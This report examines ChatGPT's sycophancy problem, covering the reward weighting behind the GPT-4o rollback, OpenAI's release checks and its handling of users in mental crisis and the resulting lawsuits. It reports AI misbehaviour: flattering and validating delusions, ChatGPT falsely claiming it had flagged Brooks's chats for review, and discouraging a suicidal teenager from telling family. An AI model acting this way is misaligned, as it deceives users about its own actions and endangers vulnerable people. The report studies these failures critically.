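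OpenAI hasn't published the weights or described the primary signal, but an invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a user asks about a bad business idea, and the model can give a frank answer or a flattering one. The primary signal scores the frank answer 0.9 and the flattering one 0.5. Signals based on what users like score them 0.6 and 0.9. If the primary signal has weight $w$, the total reward is

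$$R = w \times \text{primary score} + (1-w) \times \text{user score}$$

Suppose also that engineers are considering three changes, each moving 20% of the total weight from the primary signal to the user signals.

| Changes made | Weight of primary signal | Reward for frank answer | Reward for flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Any one | 80% | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Any two | 60% | 0.78 | 0.66 |
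| All three | 40% | 0.72 | 0.74 |

Engineers who tested each change alone would find that the frank answer still earned a much higher reward than the flattering one. With all three changes together, the flattering answer earns more, because the primary signal's weight has fallen below 43%, the point at which the two rewards are equal. The margin is tiny, but training repeats the comparison many times. If each round raised the odds of the flattering answer by 2%, even odds would become about 52 to 1 after 200 rounds.

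User ratings favour flattery partly because people give them straight after reading the answer. Someone told that their cafe idea has potential may press thumbs-up, and is unlikely to go back and change the rating if the cafe fails. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and it promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. OpenAI's head of model behaviour said in a Reddit question-and-answer session that the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when using the feedback, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. The brief also cites a 2023 Anthropic study, which found that models trained to predict people's preferences can favour a convincing sycophantic answer. Ratings are still useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

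Employees gave the Times a simpler explanation, that the training had put too much weight on exchanges users liked. That explanation is compatible with the post-mortem, but OpenAI hasn't published an experiment that removes the changes one at a time, so outsiders can't tell how much each contributed to the flattery.

When the post-mortem appeared, the programmer Simon Willison wrote that he was surprised OpenAI hadn't used the thumbs data this way before, since it had collected the data for years. But OpenAI had already trained GPT-4o on another kind of user preference. ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day and recorded which they preferred, according to Wall Street Journal passages that ziyunli quotes in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*. Staff called the method LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". Early versions of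 GPT-4o that relied heavily on it hadn't improved much on internal tests of science or reasoning, and some staff warned that overusing such signals could make the model unsafe. But users liked the results, and engineers kept using the signals in later updates. That may be why GG was too flattering even though it lacked the April changes.

### Why the checks did not stop the release

OpenAI's offline evaluations covered maths, coding, chat performance and personality, and HH generally did well on them. None of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy, even though the Model Spec said the model should help users, "not flatter them or agree with them all the time". OpenAI's researchers were studying related problems, such as mirroring and emotional reliance, but that work wasn't yet part of the release process. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

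OpenAI had safety tests that could block a launch. These tests mostly covered malicious use, such as requests for help with a crime, and high-stakes questions about subjects like suicide and health. They did not cover excessive praise for an ordinary user's business plan.

The A/B test had a different weakness. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and how much people used the product, all of which reflect how much users liked HH. Training had already rewarded HH for pleasing users, so the test was not an independent check. Twitter missed the bias in its cropping model partly because it ran too few trials, but a larger A/B test would only have measured HH's popularity more precisely.

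The complaints after the release don't prove that most users disliked HH. Hill and Valentino-DeVries attribute them to OpenAI's "most vocal users", who could compare screenshots and see that ChatGPT was praising everybody. A person in the A/B test saw only their own conversations, where a compliment could seem deserved.

The last check was the expert testers' "vibe check". OpenAI wrote in its post-mortem that hands-on testing hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy, though some testers said the model "felt" slightly off and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. But a member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the Times that HH had been too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. If these employees are right, the warning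 was much more specific than OpenAI's account suggests.

OpenAI had to weigh the judgement of a few specialists against favourable test results and a measured preference among users. Some testers will dislike almost any change of tone, so OpenAI could not treat every objection as decisive. It launched the model because of the users' response, and a week later described that decision as "the wrong call". A sycophancy test would have given the specialists a number to set against the users' ratings.

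### The promised reforms

In the post-mortem, OpenAI promised to:

- approve the model's behaviour explicitly before each launch, and treat problems with personality, reliability, deception or invented facts as launch-blocking, even if the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B test looks good
- give more weight to hands-on testing
- improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and add sycophancy tests to the release process
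- test more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec
- let volunteers try some versions in an extra "alpha" phase before launch
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

The best evidence of reform is OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published with the next major model that August. OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy on conversations resembling real ones and used the scores as a reward signal in post-training. In the offline test, where lower is better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's standard model 0.052, and the GPT-5 version that reasons before answering 0.040. In early A/B tests on real traffic, GPT-5 was sycophantic 69% less often than GPT-4o with free users and 75% less often with paying users.

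Those are large improvements, and OpenAI made them in a little over three months. But a model trained to do well on one test of sycophancy will tend to do well on similar tests, even if it still flatters users in ways those tests don't detect. OpenAI also reported only the relative reduction. If 5% of GPT-4o's answers had been sycophantic, a 69% reduction would still leave 15.5 million sycophantic answers in every billion.

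It's less clear whether OpenAI now lets behaviour problems block a launch. It doesn't appear to have announced a case in which one did. When it changed ChatGPT's default models in August 2026, it published test results, *GPT-5.6* (2026), that compare the new models with the previous months' updates. This is far more information than users got in April 2025. The document includes tests of emotional reliance, which OpenAI had researched but not made part of its release process in 2025, but it gives no score for sycophancy. OpenAI may still test for sycophancy privately.

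The same document shows that OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol even though it did worse than the previous default model on a safety test. In simulated long conversations about self-harm, which OpenAI had designed to be difficult, 9.9% of its messages broke OpenAI's policies, compared with 3.3% for the previous model, a statistically significant increase. OpenAI went ahead because trials with real users had shown no increase in undesirable responses, and said it would investigate why the two results differed. As in April 2025, OpenAI relied on an online trial despite a contrary warning, but this trial was better because it measured bad answers and not just popularity.

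### Return visits and "Code Orange"

In early 2023, OpenAI decided to track usage of its products by the hour, day, week and month. Nick Turley, who became head of ChatGPT, told the Times that the decision was "controversial at the time", because the company's researchers cared more about impressive demonstrations. By April 2025, the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure of success.

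OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong defended the measure, saying that a return visit "shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". The company calls its aim "healthy engagement". The argument has some merit, since people tend to abandon a tool that wastes their time, and a single thumbs-up is weaker evidence of usefulness than months of regular use.

But people may also return for the flattery. *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article, describes a Stanford study published in *Science* in March 2026. In an experiment with 2,405 people, those who talked to a sycophantic chatbot just once about a personal conflict became surer that they were right and less willing to apologise. They also trusted the chatbot more and were keener to use it again. On one exploratory measure, the share who apologised or admitted fault fell from 75% to 50%. A company that measured success by return rate would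 count these users the same as those who came back because ChatGPT had fixed a computer program.

GPT-5 soon put OpenAI's priorities in conflict. OpenAI launched it in August 2025 and tried to retire GPT-4o at the same time. The new model was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking, but some users found it colder and said they felt they had lost a friend. After the backlash, OpenAI quickly restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. In mid-October Altman said the company had mitigated the serious mental-health problems and could let ChatGPT be friendlier again. Users could then choose among personalities, as OpenAI had promised after the April rollback.

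That month Turley declared a "Code Orange" to all employees. According to four employees who could see the message, Turley wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set the goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. The company partly attributed its difficulties to the version that had reduced sycophancy, though staff could also pursue the goal without flattery, by making the product faster or more accurate.

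In December, Altman declared a "code red", which according to Quartz is the most urgent of OpenAI's three alert levels, above yellow and orange. ChatGPT had 800 million users a week, but Google's Gemini had reached 650 million a month and was improving quickly. In the memo, Altman called for "better use of user signals" and said that OpenAI should be at the top of rankings like LM Arena, where users see two answers to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer. In *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats*, Tangermann took this to mean that OpenAI would seek more engagement even if ChatGPT became more sycophantic. The memo's wording doesn't establish that, because user signals also include complaints and OpenAI could have combined them with its new sycophancy score. But LM Arena rewards whatever people like at first sight, as the thumbs-up signal did. In Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared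 'Code Red' Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025), Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said the company had declared code reds before and described them as a way to focus staff on one goal.

### The retirement of GPT-4o

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. The company said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that their feedback about its warmth had helped shape GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The figure was low partly because OpenAI offered GPT-4o only to people paying at least $20 a month and made them select it from a submenu for every new chat.

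People briefed on the decision gave the Wall Street Journal another reason. Officials had said in internal meetings that GPT-4o's potential for harm was difficult to contain, and that they preferred to move users to safer models. By then, users and bereaved families were suing OpenAI. The company was giving up a model that had helped its business, as staff credited GPT-4o with helping to produce big jumps in ChatGPT's daily users in 2024 and 2025, though most of those users had already stopped using it.

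More than 20,000 people signed petitions against GPT-4o's retirement, and some users started building their own replacements (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*). Altman had said in October that some users loved the model and that it was causing others harm they didn't want. The same warmth seems to have caused both effects, so OpenAI could not easily have kept what users loved without also keeping the harm.

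### How sycophantic chatbots are now

Agreement isn't sycophantic when the user is right, so researchers need a baseline for comparison. The Stanford study used people's replies to the same requests for advice. Humans endorsed what the user had done in 39% of cases, and the 11 models did so 49 percentage points more often on average. The researchers also gave the models about 2,000 stories from a Reddit forum, all by writers whom most commenters had judged to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of them. Some of the commenters' majority judgments may have been mistaken, but probably not half of them.

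*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested 102 models from 17 companies, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1, which were among the leading models in September 2026. It measured whether each model gave more arguments for or against the choice a person was already leaning towards, and every model gave more in favour. The study's standard chatbots, based on GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, were more sycophantic than 73.5% of the others.

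The researchers found no trend towards more sycophancy over time. *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, a Russian news report by Губайловский, describes another Stanford study, which tracked known weaknesses of language models. Nearly half disappeared, on average 16 months after a paper first described them, but three got worse, including the tendency to agree with the user. The two studies used different tests, which may explain why their results differ, but neither suggests that companies have solved the problem.

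Progress can also reverse within one company. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) tested three generations of Google's Gemini, with thousands of answers from each. Average sycophancy rose from 1.43 in Gemini 2.0 to 1.83 in Gemini 2.5, then fell to 1.48 in Gemini 3.0, which was not significantly different from the Gemini 2.0 score. The increase was small overall and concentrated in particular categories and versions.

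Users' impressions are no more consistent. In September 2026, some complained that ChatGPT flattered them as much as ever, but a reporter who tried five ways of provoking it reached a different conclusion in TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*.

Part of the explanation may be that sycophancy varies widely by subject. Anthropic used a classifier to check conversations in which people had asked Claude for personal guidance, looking at signs such as whether Claude pushed back and whether its praise matched the merit of the idea. According to the results Willison quotes, 9% of the conversations included sycophantic behaviour, but the share was 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality. A company that measures only the average could miss a serious increase in one subject. If relationships made up a tenth of the conversations and sycophancy there doubled to 50%, the overall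 rate would rise by 2.5 percentage points.

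## ChatGPT and users in mental distress

An average over all conversations can also hide danger to a small group. A chatbot that agrees too readily is a nuisance to most users, but it can seriously harm someone who believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. Few users are in such a state in any one week, but ChatGPT has so many users that even a tiny share is hundreds of thousands of people. Some OpenAI staff were worried about such users before ChatGPT existed.

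### Warnings from 2020 to early 2025

In 2020 OpenAI was already letting outside developers build on its language model. One of them made Replika, an app for creating chatbot friends. Many people fell in love with their Replika companions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that when the app began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote online that they needed the companions to manage depression or suicidal feelings. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested how the model handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance.

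OpenAI staff argued in memos and on Slack about whether to let Replika use the company's technology. Krueger and some colleagues thought it was risky, while others thought adults should be free to do what they wanted. The two companies eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for "adult content". The ban limited what developers could build but didn't improve the model's answers to a suicidal person. Krueger later told the Times that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

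OpenAI first studied ChatGPT's effect on users' emotional well-being in 2024, after it developed a more humanlike voice for the chatbot. Some outside testers had told the voice "I'll miss you" when their testing ended. OpenAI's safety researchers and a team at MIT analysed a survey of more than 4,000 users and ran a month-long study of 981 people who used ChatGPT daily. The voice made no difference, but the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. That doesn't prove that heavy use harmed them, because lonely or troubled people may use a chatbot more.

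The study suggested encouraging people to take a break during very long sessions. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the researchers weren't sure how hard to push the product team for this, and some of their colleagues doubted the findings because the study had few participants and, in their view, a loose design. The idea lapsed until months later, when reports emerged of severe effects on some users. The critics had a point about size, since at the rate OpenAI later estimated for possible psychosis or mania, a group of 981 people would contain fewer than one case on average. But a reminder to take a break needs little proof, because it barely inconveniences users even if it turns out to be useless.

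The findings appeared online in March 2025, the same month that Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a wave of emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing the mysteries of the universe. Altman asked a few colleagues to look into it. OpenAI's investigators were then searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for signs of self-harm or distress in conversations. The company tested its models on questions about suicide before launch, but a fixed set of prompts can't measure how many real users are in trouble. By November, the Times had found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental-health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital, and three died.

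### What OpenAI's figures count

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) gave initial estimates of the share of users who showed signs of distress. The table converts these shares into numbers of people, based on ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
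| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Some people show more than one kind of sign, so adding up the rows would count them more than once. For suicide, the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also covers implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

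The figures for messages are lower than those for users because people in distress also write about other things. If users with possible signs of psychosis or mania send as many messages as everyone else, about one in seven of their messages shows such signs. If they send ten times as many, about one in 70 does. A system that checks one message at a time will find no such signs in most of their messages.

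The estimates measure users' condition, not harm that ChatGPT caused. People had psychosis and suicidal thoughts long before chatbots, and some turn to ChatGPT because they are already unwell. Pulitzer Center's *AI Psychosis* (2026), an investigation for the Observer newspaper, opens with the claim that chatbot dependence reportedly affects hundreds of thousands of people every week, "leading to depression, breakdown and even death". OpenAI's figures can't establish that dependence leads to these outcomes. They could also understate the danger, because most people prone to delusional thinking would show no signs in an ordinary week. Mental-health professionals told the Times that this group, which may make up 5% to 15% of the population, is among the most vulnerable to constant validation.

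The estimates also depend heavily on the detector. A detector that wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000 would produce a figure of 0.05% even if there were no real cases. OpenAI acknowledged that small differences in measurement could change its numbers significantly, and that it had to accept some false alarms to find a useful share of real cases. Members of its advisory council on well-being don't know how it arrived at the psychosis figure, according to the Pulitzer Center investigation, and the company hasn't disclosed its detection methods.

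OpenAI could get closer to measuring harm by using its A/B tests. If one version of ChatGPT raised the share of users showing possible signs of psychosis or mania from 0.07% to 0.077%, a trial would need about 2.4 million people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Each group would be only 0.3% of ChatGPT's weekly users. False alarms would raise the number needed, but ChatGPT would still have enough users for the comparison. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published such a comparison.

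### Five steps from definition to repair

OpenAI describes a five-step method. Staff first define the problem by mapping the kinds of harm that might occur. They then begin to measure it with tests, real conversations and research on users. Outside experts in mental health and safety review the definitions and policies. Staff then try to reduce the harm through post-training and product changes. They measure again to see whether the changes worked, and repeat the process where necessary.

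OpenAI puts the definitions into detailed guides it calls taxonomies. Each describes the features of a sensitive conversation and how ChatGPT should and should not respond. The mental-health taxonomy covers severe symptoms, such as psychosis and mania, and weaker signs, such as an isolated delusion. The emotional-reliance taxonomy has to distinguish healthy use from an exclusive attachment to ChatGPT that damages someone's relationships, well-being or obligations.

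In OpenAI's example of the desired behaviour, a user thinks that passing aircraft are stealing their thoughts and inserting new ones. ChatGPT acknowledges the user's fear but tells them plainly that nothing in the sky can control their thoughts. It suggests ways to calm down and asks whether they feel able to talk to a professional or someone they trust. Contradicting the belief is difficult for a model that has learned to please users, because the user wants it to agree.

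More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary-care practitioners contributed to the work. Some wrote ideal answers to difficult prompts, and others rated different models' answers or advised on the general approach.

OpenAI also changed the product around the model. It expanded access to crisis hotlines and introduced the break reminders that the safety researchers had suggested. When it announced the reminders, OpenAI wrote that less time in the product is often "a sign it worked". It also began using a router, software that chooses which model answers, to send parts of conversations that showed acute distress to models that reason before answering. OpenAI (2025) later switched some of these conversations to GPT-5 Instant, a faster model, to give users helpful answers sooner.

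### How much the answers improved

OpenAI measured the October update in several ways. Psychiatrists and psychologists compared more than 1,800 answers to difficult conversations from the new GPT-5 and earlier models. An automated system graded the previous and new versions of GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area. OpenAI also estimated the change in real use.

| Area | Fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o, according to clinicians | Automated score, previous GPT-5 | Automated score, new GPT-5 | Fewer undesired answers in real use |
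|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and related symptoms | 39% | 27% | 92% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 52% | 77% | 91% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 42% | 50% | 97% | About 80% |

The automated scores improved much more than the clinicians' ratings in two of the three areas. For psychosis and mania, the share of answers that failed the automated test fell from 73% to 8%, a reduction of 89%, but clinicians found only 39% fewer undesired answers. The two comparisons used different older models and perhaps different conversations, so their results need not match. But part of the gap is probably because OpenAI used the same taxonomies to teach the model and to grade it, so the automated score mainly measures how well the model learned OpenAI's own rules.

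Clinicians agreed on whether an answer was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time. Two clinicians who guessed at random, each calling half of the answers undesirable, would agree 50% of the time, so the actual agreement was about halfway between chance and perfect. Because of this disagreement, a score of 92% on the automated test doesn't mean that a given clinician would approve of 92% of the answers.

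OpenAI deliberately chose test conversations that were likely to produce bad answers, so the result doesn't mean that ChatGPT fails 8% of real users who show signs of psychosis. On typical conversations, both versions might score close to 100%, and the test would show no difference between them.

Suppose ChatGPT handles a billion messages a day, 100,000 of them show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and the model fails on 8% of test conversations. If all 100,000 were as hard as the test conversations, the model would give 8,000 bad answers a day. If only 5,000 were that hard and the model failed on 0.5% of the others, it would give 875 bad answers a day with the same test score.

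The estimates from real use avoid this problem, but they are only relative. OpenAI didn't publish the rate before or after the update, and it can count bad answers only in the conversations its detectors find.

Outside tests broadly supported the claim of improvement. In October 2025, the child-safety group Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab, told the Times that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental-health problems and gave advice suited to the condition. The MIT lab that had worked with OpenAI also found that GPT-5 did significantly better in simulated crises but still faltered when users described feeling addicted to chatbots. OpenAI's automated score was highest for emotional reliance, although the lab may not have tested the same version.

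### Why safeguards weakened in long conversations

Vasan's one serious reservation was that GPT-5 couldn't detect harmful patterns over a long conversation. OpenAI had acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could "degrade" in long exchanges. The company later said it had made meaningful improvements.

The way a chatbot works suggests why ChatGPT may keep encouraging a user throughout a long conversation. The model writes each answer as a continuation of the conversation so far. At the start, post-training and the system prompt largely determine the tone. After hundreds of messages, the text also contains hundreds of examples of ChatGPT encouraging the user, and a model trained to continue text tends to keep to the pattern. Training and tests that concentrate on short exchanges would do little to correct this.

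The danger may also have no obvious starting point. Tom Pollak, a neuropsychiatrist at King's College London, and colleagues found a common pattern in cases of delusions linked to chatbots. People begin with practical questions, come to trust the chatbot, and move on to personal or philosophical subjects, where it validates whatever they write. A safeguard triggered only by mentions of suicide can miss weeks of such conversations.

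Longer conversations also give the model more chances to fail. OpenAI estimated that its latest models remained more than 95% reliable in a set of especially difficult long conversations. If each answer independently had a 95% chance of being acceptable, there would be a 64% chance of at least one bad answer in 20.

But models don't have to get worse as conversations go on. Luke Nicholls, a doctoral researcher at City University of New York, tested five models in conversations with a simulated user who became steadily more delusional. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 became safer as the conversation grew more disturbing, because the extra context helped them recognise a crisis. GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro validated the delusions and sometimes added to them. Grok often treated disturbing messages as role-play and never checked whether the user was serious. Google updated Gemini after the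 study, and Nicholls said the new version appeared safer.

But progress hasn't been steady. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI launched in August 2026, broke the company's policies more often than the previous model did in simulated long conversations about self-harm.

OpenAI has also tried giving its models summaries of earlier context that bears on safety. It reports that safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm, and by 52% in cases of possible harm to others. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. An error in a summary could matter more than one in an ordinary answer, because it might lead the model to wrongly treat someone as suicidal in later conversations too.

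### A conversation of a million words

One user's records show how these failures combine. *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals* (Zeff, 2025) describes Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old Canadian who spent 21 days in May 2025 talking to ChatGPT. Brooks had no history of mental illness, but came to believe he had discovered a kind of mathematics powerful enough to take down the internet. According to Fortune (2025), he broke free of the delusion with help from another chatbot, Google's Gemini.

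Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI for nearly four years, obtained the full transcripts from Brooks. They contain over a million words. Adler (2025) reports in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* that OpenAI's safety tooling repeatedly flags ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. This suggests that software could have recognised that something was wrong, but it doesn't prove that anyone at OpenAI saw a flag at the time or show how many harmless conversations the same tooling would flag.

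Repeated flags are much better evidence than single ones. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages and catches only 20% of harmful ones, making it unreliable on any single message. If staff review only conversations with at least five flags in 50 messages, they will find 98% of those in which every message is harmful, and only about one harmless conversation in 7,000. These figures assume that errors are independent. In practice, a novelist writing about a delusional character could trigger the classifier repeatedly, so the real false-alarm rate would be higher.

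When Brooks realised what had happened, he asked ChatGPT to report itself to OpenAI. It said it was escalating the conversation for internal review, and later said it had submitted several critical flags. It had made this up. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT cannot request a human review or see whether automatic systems have flagged a conversation. Another distressed user, who died in April 2025, believed he was sending messages to OpenAI's executives through ChatGPT. Adler recommends giving chatbots an up-to-date list of their features and regularly testing whether they describe their own abilities honestly.

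Brooks also wrote to OpenAI's support staff, describing severe psychological effects and offering the transcripts. They replied with instructions for changing the name ChatGPT called him. When he protested, he got a general message about chatbots' mistakes, and a third attempt went no better. Adler sympathizes somewhat with the company because support staff receive an enormous number of questions and many of them aren't equipped to deal with a crisis. But Brooks's detailed complaint was evidence of a failure that OpenAI's investigators hadn't been looking for, and nobody who received it seemed able to pass it on to the people who could use it.

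### Adam Raine and the lawsuits

Adam Raine, from California, signed up for ChatGPT in 2024 for help with schoolwork. He began talking to it about suicide in March 2025 and died the following month, aged 16. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, ChatGPT periodically suggested that he call a crisis hotline, but it also discouraged him from telling his family about his intentions. Shortly before his death, it gave him harmful instructions. His parents sued OpenAI for wrongful death that August.

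OpenAI has expressed its deepest sympathy for the family and argues that the original complaint quoted selected parts of the chats that need more context. According to PolitiFact, the company also said that Adam had shown risk factors for suicide long before he used ChatGPT, and that he broke its terms of use, which prohibit using the chatbot for suicide or self-harm. His earlier risk makes it harder to prove that ChatGPT caused his death. But crisis safeguards exist for people who are already at risk, and terms of use are unlikely to restrain someone who is suicidal.

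In November 2025, seven more families sued OpenAI. By April 2026, the Observer had counted at least 26 cases, some in court and others only reported, in which people blamed a death or serious psychiatric harm on chatbots from OpenAI, Google or the role-playing app Character.AI. Some suits had settled and 14 were continuing, 12 of which involved GPT-4o. The Human Line, a support group for people who have had delusions after long conversations with chatbots, had collected another 376 accounts of psychiatric emergencies.

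These counts have the opposite weakness from OpenAI's figures. Each case describes an injury and a possible cause, but nobody knows how many similar cases never reached a lawyer or reporter, or how many vulnerable people ChatGPT helped. A trial might decide who was responsible for one death without establishing either number.

In June 2026, as OpenAI prepared to sell shares to the public, several American states subpoenaed it about the safety of its users, according to ABC News' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm as IPO looms* (2026).

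### Safeguards for teenagers

After the Raine lawsuit, OpenAI introduced alerts for parents whose children indicate plans to harm themselves. It also said it would verify users' ages and give teenagers a more restrictive model.

Common Sense Media later tested the resulting product, ChatGPT for Teens. Bonifacic (2026), in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, reports that it failed in five key areas. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, reports that the guardrails were not working as OpenAI had promised. Chakarian (2026), in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*, describes a breakdown in the alerts to parents, which bears directly on cases like Adam Raine's. OpenAI published its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT around the same time.

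A year earlier, Common Sense Media had taken part in the comparison that favoured GPT-5 over GPT-4o, so its verdict is unlikely to reflect simple hostility to OpenAI. Its tests show that the safeguards can fail but, like OpenAI's hard test cases, don't measure how often they fail in ordinary use.

For an alert to work, the system also has to identify the user as a teenager, recognise the danger and reach a parent. If each of these steps worked 90% of the time, independently of the others, parents would hear about only 73% of the emergencies. A better chatbot model can't make up for a wrong age or a message that doesn't arrive. An alert may also endanger teenagers who are in distress about something a parent has done.

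### Reading private chats and calling for help

OpenAI now searches for discussions of suicide and self-harm, but someone still has to decide what to do about them. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that searches through millions of ChatGPT messages and can't keep up with the disturbing content. One woman, Sarah, used to feel that her job was reading people's diaries.

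If reviewers spent five minutes on each of the 1.2 million people a week who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, the work would take roughly 100,000 hours a week, or about 2,500 full-time staff. Five minutes is often too short. Reading all of Brooks's transcripts, for example, would take 67 hours at 250 words a minute.

A review team that is slightly too small soon falls far behind. If 1,000 flagged chats arrive each day and reviewers can read 900, the backlog after a month is 3,000, and a new chat waits more than three days. OpenAI could use software to put the most urgent chats first, but people whose danger the software underestimates would then wait longest. It could also hire more reviewers. A staff of 2,500 would be a large expense, but a company valued at $500 billion in 2025 could afford it.

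More reviewers would mean more strangers reading private conversations. Cox (2026) reports in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that people already read ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models, and that some of those chats include sensitive personal information. Users may decide not to write a message if they know that a human may read it or send it to a parent or the police.

NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, who confided her suicidal thoughts to a chatbot but not to her therapist, parents or best friend. She died at 29. An alert from the chatbot might have reached people who could have helped her, but if she had known it could send one, she might not have confided in it either.

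OpenAI faced a similar choice about a user who might harm others. In June 2025, its checks for misuse, including use that might further violence, flagged Jesse Van Rootselaar's account. The company banned the account but did not refer her to the police, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). Canadian police alleged that in February 2026 she killed eight people and injured about 25 in the town of Tumbler Ridge, then took her own life. Fortune (2026) reports that Canada's justice minister told OpenAI the government would make changes if the company didn't do so very quickly. Altman later apologised to the town.

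The case is a strong argument for contacting the police sooner, but everybody now knows that it ended in killings. OpenAI's staff don't know how a case will end when they see a flag, and with dangers this rare, most flags are false alarms even if the classifier is accurate. Suppose the company judges that ignoring a real emergency is 20 times as bad as raising a false alarm. It should then act whenever the chance of an emergency is above about 5%. If it called the police about 100,000 people who were all just above that level, about 95,000 of the calls would be mistaken.

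The amount of evidence OpenAI needs before acting on signs of distress should depend on the response. Showing a hotline number to someone who doesn't need it does little harm, so ChatGPT can do that on weak evidence. Switching to a more careful model or pausing the conversation inconveniences the user somewhat more, but still doesn't expose private messages to anyone. An unexpected police visit can frighten or endanger a person in crisis, and may stop them from ever confiding in the chatbot again. OpenAI would need much stronger evidence for that, and sometimes only a person reading the chat can provide it.

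## What staff report across companies, and what safety teams can stop

The failures described so far all became public, and companies that have avoided publicity may work differently. Several groups of researchers have interviewed people who build or check AI products at many companies, usually without naming them. Most of the interviews concern ordinary projects rather than scandals, but many of the same obstacles come up.

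### Interviews from 2019 to 2023

Practitioners usually speak of fairness rather than bias, because they also have to decide whether a difference between groups is acceptable.

*Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2019) draws on interviews with 35 practitioners and a survey of 267. Academic researchers were then focused on correcting models, but practitioners often wanted help collecting better training data. Many had no record of individual users' race or sex, which most academic methods require. Teams often learned of a problem only when customers complained or journalists wrote about it.

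*Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021) draws on interviews with 26 people at 19 organisations. One of the researchers, Rumman Chowdhury, later led Twitter's ethics team. The researchers found that organisations mostly acted after bad publicity or under pressure from regulators. Much of the responsible AI work depended on people who took it on because they cared about it, and it counted for little under the usual measures of success, such as revenue and engagement.

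In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) describe technology workers whose jobs included AI ethics as entrepreneurs inside their own companies. The workers they spoke to struggled to get attention in companies that prioritised product launches. Managers set numerical goals, and ethics was hard to quantify. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships the workers relied on. They had to win colleagues over personally, and raising objections was risky, especially for people from marginalised groups.

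### Eleven engineers at seven large companies

Yan, Harvey and colleagues (2025) describe the largest companies in more detail in *Fairness-in-the-Workflow*. In 2022 they interviewed 11 engineers and researchers at seven companies, each with more than a billion customers a year. All 11 built recommender systems, which choose and rank what users see, such as posts in a social-media feed. They first asked about a recent project and brought up fairness later, to judge how central it was to people's own descriptions of their work.

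Every company had a fairness team under some name, and every engineer felt a personal interest in fairness and an explicit duty to work on it. But they all spent 10% of their working time or less on it. Most were neutral about having more time. One wished for more but accepted the company's priorities, because improving "'important' metrics brings more impact". Somebody had to repair a system immediately if it went down, but engineers didn't treat unfairness as that urgent.

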